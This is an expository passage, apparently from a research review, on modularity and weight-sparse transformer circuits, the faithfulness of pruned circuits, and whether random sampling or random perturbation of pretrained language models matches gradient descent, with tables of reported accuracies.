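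A learned mask can mislead because the search may assemble a subnetwork that the intact network never uses in that way. Masks can find subnetworks that perform well in networks with random weights. The inverted masks are better evidence because they test what the remaining weights can do without the supposed module. However, they remove the module all at once, unlike the adversarial ablations used with VPD.

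### How separate the wiring has to be

If structural modules reliably had separate functions, researchers could find a network's functional parts from its weights alone. In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested for this separation by building networks from two densely connected groups of 100 units and varying *p*, the fraction of possible connections present between the groups.

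Each group received an image of one digit. The network had to output one of the two digits if both digits were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each group could specialise in its own digit and send the other group a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

They measured structural modularity by *Q*, the share of connections that stay within a group minus the share expected by chance. For these networks,

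*Q* = ½ × (1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*)

which is 0 when every possible connection exists and 0.5 when the groups are disconnected. They had three measures of specialisation: how well a group's output could identify each digit after passing through a bottleneck of five units, how many of the weights in a digit's learned mask lay in each group, and how closely a group's activity followed each digit.

By the first and third measures, specialisation began to rise only when *Q* exceeded 0.49, where fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the groups exist in each direction. By the mask measure, it began to rise at a lower *Q*, but not substantially until *Q* was about 0.4. At *Q* = 0.35, where about 18% of the possible connections between the groups exist, there was little or no specialisation, even though the two groups would be obvious from the wiring.

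At *Q* = 0.49, about 1% of a group's connections lead to the other group. In the 2020 image classifiers, at least 43% of a typical cluster's link strength led to other clusters. The comparison is rough, because the networks and tasks differ and one figure counts connections while the other adds up their strengths. It still suggests that a network can score as more modular than its shuffled copies without being close to having modules with separate functions. But Béna and Goodman studied only one task and two groups, and other tasks might need less separation.

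### Training networks to have separable parts

Gradient descent can also be made to favour modularity directly. Filan and colleagues added a penalty that falls as a network becomes easier to divide, which made a small digit classifier more modular with little loss of accuracy. Another of their methods changes only the starting weights. Before training, it randomly assigns hidden units to groups and strengthens the weights within each group.

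Later studies found indirect ways to encourage modules. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) used a penalty based on noise that grows with a unit's activity. Networks that had to compute four independent functions then developed separate wiring for them. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) instead penalised the total size of the weights and measured modularity with connections weighted by their importance to the output. In both studies the designers gave the networks several distinct tasks, so it was clear what the modules should be, whereas text prediction has no predefined list of tasks.

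Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a stricter constraint to language models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many of them.

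They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. A node in these circuits is a small unit, such as one neuron or one channel of an attention head, and an edge is one nonzero weight. A learned mask deleted as many nodes as possible, replacing their activations with averages, while keeping the task loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right token. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

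One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, closes a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron in the first perceptron layer detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. The model can still match the quotation marks when only this circuit is kept, but does so much worse when only this circuit is deleted.

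The circuit is small, but its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, of which the circuit uses 9. Only some of its nodes have the same meaning throughout the training text.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the signal over all the tokens so far, and classifies the list as nested if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has an average of 0.1, and a nested list with two has 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. If the nested list grows to twenty tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the model should misclassify it as flat. Gao and colleagues used the mechanism to predict this failure on long nested lists, which were outside the original task, and found it in both the full model and dense models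 of similar ability.

### The cost in capability

Among models with the same total number of weights, those with more weights set to zero had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making a model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made its circuits smaller and its predictions better. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones. In their 2026 review, Barez and colleagues say that keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still an unsolved problem.

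Sparsity may reduce performance less if only attention has to be sparse. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make attention sparse in a trained model without increasing its loss. The model then relies on fewer heads and connections to do a task. The original model evidently didn't need many of its attention connections, although it may have been using them before they were removed.

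### Whether the small circuits are the model's own

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", took only about 10 nodes, but a method that finds a small circuit for a task the model doesn't perform can also find the wrong circuit for a real one.

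Drori also tested sentences with two names, in which the right pronoun, "him" or "her", matches the first. The pruning examples always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could get them right either by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two rules disagree when both people are men or both are women. The full model was right on 81% of such sentences, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on these sentences.

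Some nodes also had one meaning in the full model and another after pruning. Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori's circuits also replaced deleted activations with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may be more faithful. The quotation-mark circuit may therefore still be right, but the failures show that a circuit's small size and good performance are not enough to establish that it is right.

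One way to avoid this problem is to test the weights without extracting a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, removed single weights and recorded where the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%.

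When tested on text that had not been used to write the rules, 15% of the nonzero weights sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably passed, compared with 9.6% in Drori's sparse model, 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in a small Pythia model. Testing on new text was essential, because 12% of Pythia's weights passed on the text used to write their rules. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison, since they have the same design and training data.

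These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and they cover only patterns in nearby tokens. They would miss weights that depend on meaning or longer passages, so the percentages could be too low. Even in the sparsest models, most nonzero weights remain unexplained.

### Evidence about ordinary training

Experiments with sparse models show that gradient descent can find separable mechanisms for simple tasks when a constraint rules out entangled ones, but they can't show that ordinary training finds the same mechanisms. Sparse models also need more computation than dense ones, which suggests that dense networks benefit from overlapping representations. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a little superposition may be fundamentally useful.

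The bracket error is evidence that dense models sometimes work similarly, but different mechanisms can make the same mistake. For a more direct comparison, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar experiment with the end of a line of code had a weaker effect. These experiments show that a signal in the sparse model can be used to control the dense one, but training had fitted the two models to each other, and a match at one point doesn't establish that the whole circuits match.

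Ordinary networks may also be easier to decompose than researchers assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the multilayer perceptron neurons of language models describe circuits as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. They traced circuits through these neurons without first training a dictionary of features. This weakens a main reason for replacing neurons with learned features, although a neuron in a sparse circuit may still have more than one function.

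## Image classifiers found by random sampling instead of gradient descent

Gradient descent produced nearly all the networks discussed so far. Some researchers have replaced it with random sampling to find out how much of the networks' success depends on gradient descent.

### Guess and check

Guess and check, named by Chiang, Ni and colleagues in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), keeps only the random draws that fit the training data. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) defines a fit as a training error no larger than some small threshold. For an image classifier, researchers usually require the right label on every training image.

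Chiang and colleagues also proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that most parameter settings that fit the training data also do well on new data. "Most" here means most by volume, where a region's volume is the share of random draws from parameter space that land in it.

### Why simple functions are common

Networks with different parameters can compute the same function, as the thermometer network does with its two units in either order. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, write P(*f*) for the share of random draws that compute the function *f*. If P(*S*) is the share of draws that fit the training set *S*, then after filtering

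P(*f*, given *S*) = P(*f*)/P(*S*) if *f* fits *S*, and 0 otherwise.

The data rule out some functions but don't change the relative frequencies of the rest. If some of the remaining functions are more common than others, they were therefore already more common before any data were used.

Suppose a single unit outputs 1 if *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b* + *c* is above zero and 0 otherwise, where *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1 and each of the three parameters is −1, 0 or 1. Of the 27 possible settings, 12 always output 0 and 4 always output 1. The other 11 each compute a different function, such as "*a* and *b*". If the training data are two examples, (0, 0) and (1, 0), both with the answer 0, four functions fit. Fifteen settings compute these functions, and 12 of them always output 0. Guess and check picks one of the 15 at random, so it finds "always 0" 80% of the time, compared with 25% if the four functions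 were equally likely. This helps if the true rule is "always 0", but if the rule is "*a* and *b*", guess and check finds it only 1 time in 15.

The high share of "always 0" is an example of simplicity bias. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites evidence that a function's probability falls exponentially as its description gets longer, and treats the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias rather than a separate principle. P(*f*) depends only on the network's design and the rule for drawing parameters, whereas whether a network generalises well depends on which new examples it is tested on.

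Adding parameters does not necessarily make a simple function rarer. Suppose each of the six weights in the thermometer network is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. The chance of drawing a network that outputs the gap between the readings is 2/729, or about 1 in 365. In a layer with ten units instead of two, any one setting of the 30 weights has a probability of about 1 in 200 trillion. But only two units are needed, and any of the other eight has no effect on the output if its outgoing weight is 0 or if neither of its incoming weights is positive. Of a unit's 27 possible settings, 17 meet this condition, so the chance of a working network is at least 90 × 17⁸/27¹⁰, or about 1 in 328.

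Much wider layers reduce the chance. With 100 units, the same calculation gives about 3 in 10¹⁹, which is still far higher than the 1 in 10¹⁴³ probability of one exact setting of all 300 weights.

### From the number of guesses to the number of examples

Pakman and colleagues summarise an argument by Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) that uses these probabilities to make a prediction about training sets. Let *p* be the chance that a single guess computes the target function. Drawing that function takes 1/*p* guesses on average, or 1,048,576 if *p* is 2⁻²⁰. Guess and check stops when it draws the target, if not earlier, because the target fits the data. The procedure therefore chooses among roughly *N* = 1/*p* candidates, however many parameters the network has.

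A candidate that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new examples gets *n* training examples right with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is less than e^(−ε*n*). The chance that any of *N* such candidates passes is then at most *N*e^(−ε*n*). To keep this chance below δ, one needs

*n* ≥ (ln *N* + ln(1/δ))/ε

With *N* = 2²⁰ and both ε and δ equal to 0.05, this is (20 ln 2 + ln 20)/0.05, or about 337. So 337 examples are enough to be about 95% sure that the chosen network is right at least 95% of the time. The number of guesses varies from run to run, and a full proof has to allow for that.

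The formula would require far more examples if *N* counted parameter settings instead of guesses. One of the classifiers that Pakman and colleagues studied has 75,958 weights, each either 1 or −1, so *N* would be 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ and the formula would require more than a million examples.

### A comparison over a million training runs

Mingard and colleagues tested whether stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a small batch of examples at each step, finds functions in the same proportions as random sampling. In one experiment, they trained a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10,000 MNIST digits to tell odd numbers from even ones, and repeated this a million times from different random starting weights. Each time, they recorded the network's labels for the same 100 test images and treated that list of labels as a function, so there were 2¹⁰⁰ possible functions, or about 10³⁰.

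Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 images is impractical, so Mingard and colleagues sampled a million times from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that exactly matches randomly drawn networks with infinitely wide layers. The trained networks and the Gaussian process samples had 913 lists of predictions in common, which accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. A few dozen lists made up 90% of each set. The average error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. They found similar agreement for pictures of clothes and for film reviews, and with several variants of SGD. They conclude that the network's design is the main reason for generalisation and that the training method makes a smaller difference.

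A match among 10³⁰ functions is less surprising than it sounds, because with error rates below 2%, most of the lists differ from the correct labels on only a few images. Mingard and colleagues also found that multiplying the probabilities of separate errors predicted the probability of those errors occurring together. The agreement therefore mainly shows that the same images are hard for both methods. This is still evidence against a strong bias specific to SGD, but only to the extent that infinitely wide networks resemble real ones.

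### Better starting weights for gradient descent

Chiang and colleagues compared SGD with methods that don't follow gradients, such as guess and check, in networks of finite width. They found that with very few training examples, the other methods did about as well as SGD on new data.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to the starting weights. With each method, they found 2,000 small convolutional networks that correctly labelled all 16 training images of zeros and sevens from MNIST. When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, average accuracy on new images was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard scheme that uses smaller starting weights, SGD's average rose to 96.3%.

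Large weights produce large scores, so once a network with large weights labels all the training images correctly, its loss and gradient are nearly zero, and gradient descent barely changes the weights. The size of the weights doesn't affect guess and check, because multiplying all the weights in a layer by the same positive number changes the size of the scores but not which one is highest.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD starting from networks found by guess and check. These networks already fit every training image, but further training almost always improved their accuracy on new images. SGD must therefore be biased toward some of the settings that fit, and those settings can't make up most of the volume, or guess and check would have found them too.

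Wider networks did better than narrower ones when trained with SGD, but about the same with guess and check. Deeper networks did worse with guess and check, and either worse or no differently with SGD. Peleg and Hein attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm of depth to how the networks are designed, at least for training sets this small.

The experiments could use only two classes and at most 32 training images. A function that assigned the two labels at random would fit 32 images about once in 4.3 billion attempts, and each additional image would double the number of attempts needed. The results are strong evidence against the volume hypothesis for tiny training sets, but they don't establish whether it holds for larger ones.

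### Wide networks and deep networks

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* that guess and check is worse than gradient descent in some cases. Their networks are simpler than image classifiers. Each one multiplies a chain of matrices, in some versions with a nonlinear function between them, and the task is to recover an unknown matrix from fewer measurements than it has entries. This is feasible because the unknown matrix has low rank. In a matrix of rank one, for example, every row is a multiple of the same row, so if the first row is 1, 2 and the second row starts with 3, its second entry must be 6.

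As the layers of a randomly drawn network get wider, the entries of its product behave more and more like independent random numbers. In the limit, keeping only the products that start with 1, 2 and 3 gives no information about the fourth entry, so guess and check does no better than a single draw that ignores the training data. Other researchers had already proved that gradient descent does well in one such case, with two linear layers and small starting weights.

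Depth has the opposite effect. The product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the first three entries of a two-by-two product are 1, 2 and 3, the fourth must be near 6. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess and check becomes almost certain to generalise well as the number of layers grows. This second theorem assumes a target of rank one, linear layers and a rule for drawing the weights that keeps the size of the product fixed. Peleg and Hein observed the opposite effect of depth, but Alexander and colleagues suggest that confounding factors may have affected those experiments.

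The newest theoretical result favours guess and check. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, studied networks whose units replace negative values with zero, like those in the thermometer network, and whose weights can take any value within fixed limits. Suppose a network of width *w* and depth *d* closely matches the true function. Then a larger network of width *W* and depth *D*, drawn at random from those that fit *n* training examples, is likely to be wrong on a share of new examples no larger than about

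*wdWD*/*n*

ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof extends the counting argument from the ten-unit layer, since a small network that works can sit inside a large one in very many ways.

With *w* = 10, *d* = 2, *W* = 100 and *D* = 5, the product *wdWD* is 10,000, so the guarantee is useful only if there are many more than 10,000 examples. This is compatible with the theorem about wide matrix products, in which Alexander and colleagues hold the number of measurements fixed while the width grows. Madhow and Wang's bound also becomes useless under those conditions.

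### Larger training sets

Pakman and colleagues suspected that the experiments conflicted because they used different amounts of data. They cite Yang and colleagues (2026), who estimated volumes for larger training sets with methods from molecular dynamics. In many of Yang and colleagues' models, the typical network that fitted the data generalised at least as well as one trained with carefully tuned SGD.

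To test training sets of intermediate size, Pakman and colleagues used classifiers whose weights are all 1 or −1, so that measuring volume becomes counting. They estimated *g*(*A*, *Q*), the number of settings with training accuracy *A* and test accuracy *Q*, using the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and accepts each change with a probability of

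min(1, *g*(old)/*g*(new))

where *g* is its current estimate for the accuracies before and after the change. Each visit to a pair of accuracies raises the estimate for that pair, which makes further visits less likely and pushes the search towards rarer pairs. When it visits every pair about equally often, the estimates are in roughly the right proportions. The longest run took 645 hours.

For each network, the table compares the most common test accuracy among settings that fit the training data with the average test accuracy reached by gradient descent. Gradient descent used either all the examples at each step (GD) or small batches (SGD). Each figure is the percentage of new images that the network assigned to the correct one of ten classes.

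| Examples | Network | MNIST, random | MNIST, GD | MNIST, SGD | Fashion-MNIST, random | Fashion-MNIST, GD | Fashion-MNIST, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Base | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| 30 | Deeper | 29.5 | 55.2 | 46.2 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 49.9 |
| 30 | Wider | 30.9 | 59.5 | 58.0 | 33.4 | 61.2 | 59.0 |
| 300 | Base | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 78.8 | 77.0 | 61.5 | 72.8 | 67.6 |
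| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 62.0 | 77.5 | 76.9 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 85.5 | 80.0 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 72.4 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 89.0 | 87.3 | 68.1 | 79.6 | 79.8 |

Gradient descent beat random sampling in every comparison, but its lead generally shrank as the number of examples grew. GD's average lead was 26.8 percentage points with 30 examples, 13.6 with 300 and 10.7 with 600. All 12 gaps (three networks, two sets of images, GD and SGD) narrowed between 30 and 300 examples, though four widened again between 300 and 600.

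Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient descent matters most when data are scarce, and that the network's design matters more as data increase. The table only partly supports this, because gaps in accuracy tend to narrow anyway as all the networks improve. Measured by the ratio of errors, the advantage of gradient descent grew on MNIST, where the typical random network made 1.6 to 1.7 times as many errors with 30 examples and 1.9 to 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from between 1.5 and 1.7 to between 1.2 and 1.6. Pakman and colleagues also acknowledge that networks with only two possible values per weight may behave differently from ordinary ones.

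### The odds of drawing a language model

Nobody could find a language model by drawing all its parameters at random. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance of drawing parameters that behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million parameters, at 1 in 10^360,000,000. Making random changes to a model that already works is much more practical.

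Scherlis and Belrose started from the trained parameters and measured how far they could move in various directions before the model's predictions changed by more than a set amount. They used these distances to estimate the volume of the surrounding region. Most of the volume can lie along a few directions in which the region extends very far, and a sample of directions easily misses them, so the true probability of landing in the region by random sampling may be much higher than estimated. They say it is unclear how close their estimates are.

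Such a small probability doesn't refute the volume hypothesis, which compares only settings that fit the data. The formula for the number of examples also depends on the logarithm of *p*, and with ε and δ still at 0.05, it gives about 17 billion examples for this *p*. The formula assumes that answers are either right or wrong, so this number indicates only the rough scale for text prediction.

The same method gives some support for the hypothesis. Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters, one of which was also trained to do badly on a separate set of images. Both fitted the ordinary training data well, but the one that generalised badly occupied a smaller volume. Scherlis and Belrose still doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, that training draws settings exactly in proportion to their volume and how well they fit. They favour a weaker version,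 in which volume determines which region training ends up in but not the exact point within it.

### Selection inside one random network

Selection can also take place within a single network. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large random network contains a small subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can be trained alone from its starting weights to match the accuracy of the whole trained network. The winning ticket still needs training, so selection accounts for only part of its accuracy.

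Ramanujan and colleagues did not train the weights in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019). Their edge-popup algorithm, as described in *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (2023), keeps each weight at its random value and gives it a score. Training adjusts the scores, and the network uses only the weights with the highest scores.

Suppose a network needs a connection of strength 0.8, and five parallel routes have random strengths of 0.62, −0.35, 0.18, 0.91 and −0.44. Keeping only the first and third gives exactly 0.8. Wider networks offer more such combinations. Ramanujan and colleagues found a subnetwork within a Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, with random weights that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and matched its performance on ImageNet.

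Chijiwa and colleagues later made the method more like repeated variation and selection in *Pruning Randomly Initialized Neural Networks with Iterative Randomization* (2021). They drew new random values for discarded weights during the search, which led to better subnetworks.

These results show that choosing connections can replace adjusting weights. But edge-popup uses gradients to improve the scores, so the results don't show that random choice would be enough. A network with just twenty weights has about a million subnetworks, and an image classifier has far too many to try at random.

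### Likely functions and unknown mechanisms

Filtering explains much about which functions a classifier is likely to learn. If the Gaussian process is a good guide, someone could use it to predict that a network trained on 10,000 digits will mislabel one or two of the 100 test images, and to identify the likely ones. But Mingard and colleagues count two networks as the same function if they give the same 100 labels, even if they compute them differently, so the probabilities contain no information about mechanisms. Competition between frequencies left a similar gap in the explanation of the modular addition network.

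Madhow and Wang prove that random networks can generalise even when some training labels are wrong. In the proof, they construct a network from a small accurate network and a device that memorises the wrong labels. They use this construction only to show that enough large networks fit the data, and they don't expect a randomly drawn network to contain the device. Researchers would have to examine the drawn network and ablate its components to find out what it contains, as they do with networks trained by gradient descent.

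## Pretrained language models improved by random changes and selection

Guess and check can improve a language model that gradient descent has already trained, though it can't produce one from scratch. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to the weights of pretrained language models, kept the variants that scored best on a task, and combined their answers. The filtering account literally describes this training method, so the question is how much of the result the filtering explains.

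Pretraining is the long first stage, in which gradient descent trains a model to predict text. Developers then adapt the model to particular tasks, usually with more gradient descent. Gan and Isola replaced gradient descent only in this later stage.

### Five thousand guesses and a vote

Their algorithm, RandOpt, has five steps:

1. Draw *N* noise vectors ε, each with one normally distributed random number per parameter.
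2. Multiply each vector by a small number σ and add it to the pretrained weights θ, which gives *N* variants θ + σε.
3. Score every variant on a small set of training examples, here 200.
4. Keep the *K* variants with the highest scores.
5. Run all *K* variants on each new question and return their most common answer.

In the main comparison, *N* was 5,000, *K* was 50, and σ was between 0.001 and 0.003. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. If the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 23, it could answer 3 × 5 + 8.

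The vote can help a lot even if no variant is better than the original model. Suppose each variant has a 40% chance of giving the right answer to a question and a 6% chance of giving each of ten wrong answers. A single variant is usually wrong, but among 50 variants the right answer gets about 20 votes and each wrong answer gets about 3.

### How common improvements are

Gan and Isola define solution density as the probability that a random change raises the model's score *s* by at least a margin *m*:

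δ(*m*) = P(*s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*)

For this measurement, the noise ε had a standard deviation of 0.005. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, density rose with size. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the share of variants that matched or beat the original rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest. On Countdown it rose from 8% to 60%.

With a margin of zero, noise that only changed which questions the model got right would match or beat the original about half the time, so 64% is less impressive than it looks. But density also rose with model size when Gan and Isola required a 5% gain in accuracy.

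They also asked whether the same variants do best at every task. For *M* tasks, they ranked the variants on each one, calculated the correlation *C*ⱼₖ between the rankings for every pair of tasks, and defined spectral discordance as

*D* = 1 − (average of *C*ⱼₖ over all pairs of different tasks)

If three tasks have pairwise correlations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average is 0.2 and *D* is 0.8. *D* is 0 when the variants rank identically on every task, and near 1 when a variant's rank on one task doesn't predict its rank on another. Across seven tasks in maths, programming, writing and chemistry, *D* increased with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the variants are specialists.

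On its own, this measure can't establish specialisation, because *D* would also be near 1 if the rankings were pure chance. And if noise damages every ability of a small model at once, its rankings will agree, so the rise in *D* could partly reflect larger models being harder to damage.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning and evolution strategies

Gan and Isola compared RandOpt with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that use gradients to make rewarded answers more likely. They also compared it with evolution strategies, which need no gradients. As described by Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, an evolution strategy draws *N* noisy variants, scores them, and updates the weights by

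θ(new) = θ + α × (1/*N*) Σᵢ *F*ᵢεᵢ

where α sets the step size and *F*ᵢ is variant *i*'s score minus the average score, divided by the standard deviation. The process then repeats from the new weights. For a single weight, suppose the noise values 1, 0 and −1 lead to scores of 3, 2 and 1. The *F* values are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the average of *F* × ε is 0.82, and with α = 0.1 the weight rises by 0.08.

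This step keeps none of the variants. The bad ones contribute as much as the good ones because the weights move away from them, so the method is closer to gradient descent than to a filter. Gan and Isola cite Qiu and colleagues, who showed in 2025 that evolution strategies could rival reinforcement learning for adapting language models.

The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. USPTO is a chemistry task in which the model assigns each reaction to one of ten classes.

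| Model | Task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy | RandOpt | Evolution strategy with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | Countdown | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 61.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | USPTO | 38.5 | 44.7 | 49.7 | 52.9 | 42.3 | 39.8 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
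| OLMo-3 7B | GSM8K | 82.9 | 88.4 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 89.5 | 90.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B | USPTO | 27.2 | 40.2 | 51.0 | 45.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |

All the methods used the same amount of training computation, but RandOpt runs 50 models on every question, while PPO, GRPO and the plain evolution strategy run one. When the evolution strategy also votes over 50 answers, it beats RandOpt in four of the six rows. Gan and Isola use RandOpt as a probe and don't present it as the better method. They conclude that after enough pretraining, the choice of adaptation method matters little.

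On GSM8K, with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a strict answer checker, RandOpt got 86.7% of the questions right, but about three fifths of its gain over the original model came from answer format. RandOpt gained 19.0 percentage points on questions where the original model had found the right number but written it in a form the checker rejected, and 12.3 points on questions the original had answered wrongly. Some of those 12.3 points may come from the vote rather than better reasoning, because the original model gave only one answer to each question.

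### Why guessing needs varied pretraining

Without pretraining, RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also failed to improve a GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters, and large gains began only at around 1.5 billion.

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a much simpler setting, a perceptron that predicts the next value of a curve from the values before it. They tried different kinds of pretraining, including none, made 1,000 variants of the network in each case by randomly changing its weights, and looked at how the variants continued a straight line. Without pretraining, small changes hardly affected the predictions, and none of the variants continued the line well. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the variants continued the line in many different ways, each resembling some shape from the mixture, and the best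 ones followed the line closely. After pretraining on lines alone, the unchanged network was already nearly perfect, so trying random changes didn't help.

After varied pretraining, small random changes to a network therefore seem to produce many different behaviours, from which a filter can select. Gan and Isola leave open whether this also explains the results in language models.

### Random biases in place of weight changes

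In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but questioned whether they have anything to do with the weights. Adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3 7B raised its accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to any single component of the first layer achieved at least 85% of that gain. If the gain came from altering one particular mechanism, it should depend much more on where the noise is added.

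They then left the weights alone. Each version of the model received a list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, and added them to its output scores before choosing the highest-scoring token:

ℓᵢ = ℓ + σεᵢ

The list stays the same for every token and every question, so each version has a fixed bias toward some words over others. Selection can work because a version that does well on the 200 training examples has the same bias on new questions. If the noise were drawn again for each question, there would be nothing to select.

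With 1,000 draws for each method, the biases raised OLMo-3 7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for weight noise. The difference was smaller when Dufour and colleagues used Gan and Isola's own code and settings, with 5,000 draws:

| Model | Task | Original | Weight noise | Random biases | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
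| OLMo-3 7B | Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| OLMo-3 7B | MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OLMo-3 7B | USPTO | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Countdown | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |

Under these conditions, the two kinds of noise showed no significant difference in performance in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The biases did significantly better in three combinations, all on reasoning tasks, and significantly worse in three, all on other tasks.

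The last column shows the results of taking the most common of 50 answers from the original model, with some randomness in its choice of tokens but no persistent noise or selection. For OLMo-3 7B, this accounts for most of the gain. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% on Countdown for a similar baseline, which made RandOpt look much better than voting alone, so the comparison depends heavily on how the baseline is run. Selection matters more for the weaker Qwen model, whose answers are too unreliable for a plain vote.

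On the chemistry task, all three Qwen models ended up at exactly 31.9% with both kinds of noise, which is the score for always naming the most common class of reaction. The 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 6.3%, so a filter can select for a large improvement that requires no knowledge of chemistry.

Selection also favors variants that scored well by chance. If 5,000 variants were equally good and their scores on the training examples varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would still score about 11 points above average. Dufour and colleagues found that the best single variant of OLMo-3 7B on Countdown gained 11 points on the examples used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. On 200 new questions, a sample of the selected variants averaged 69.7%, and random variants averaged 69.4%.

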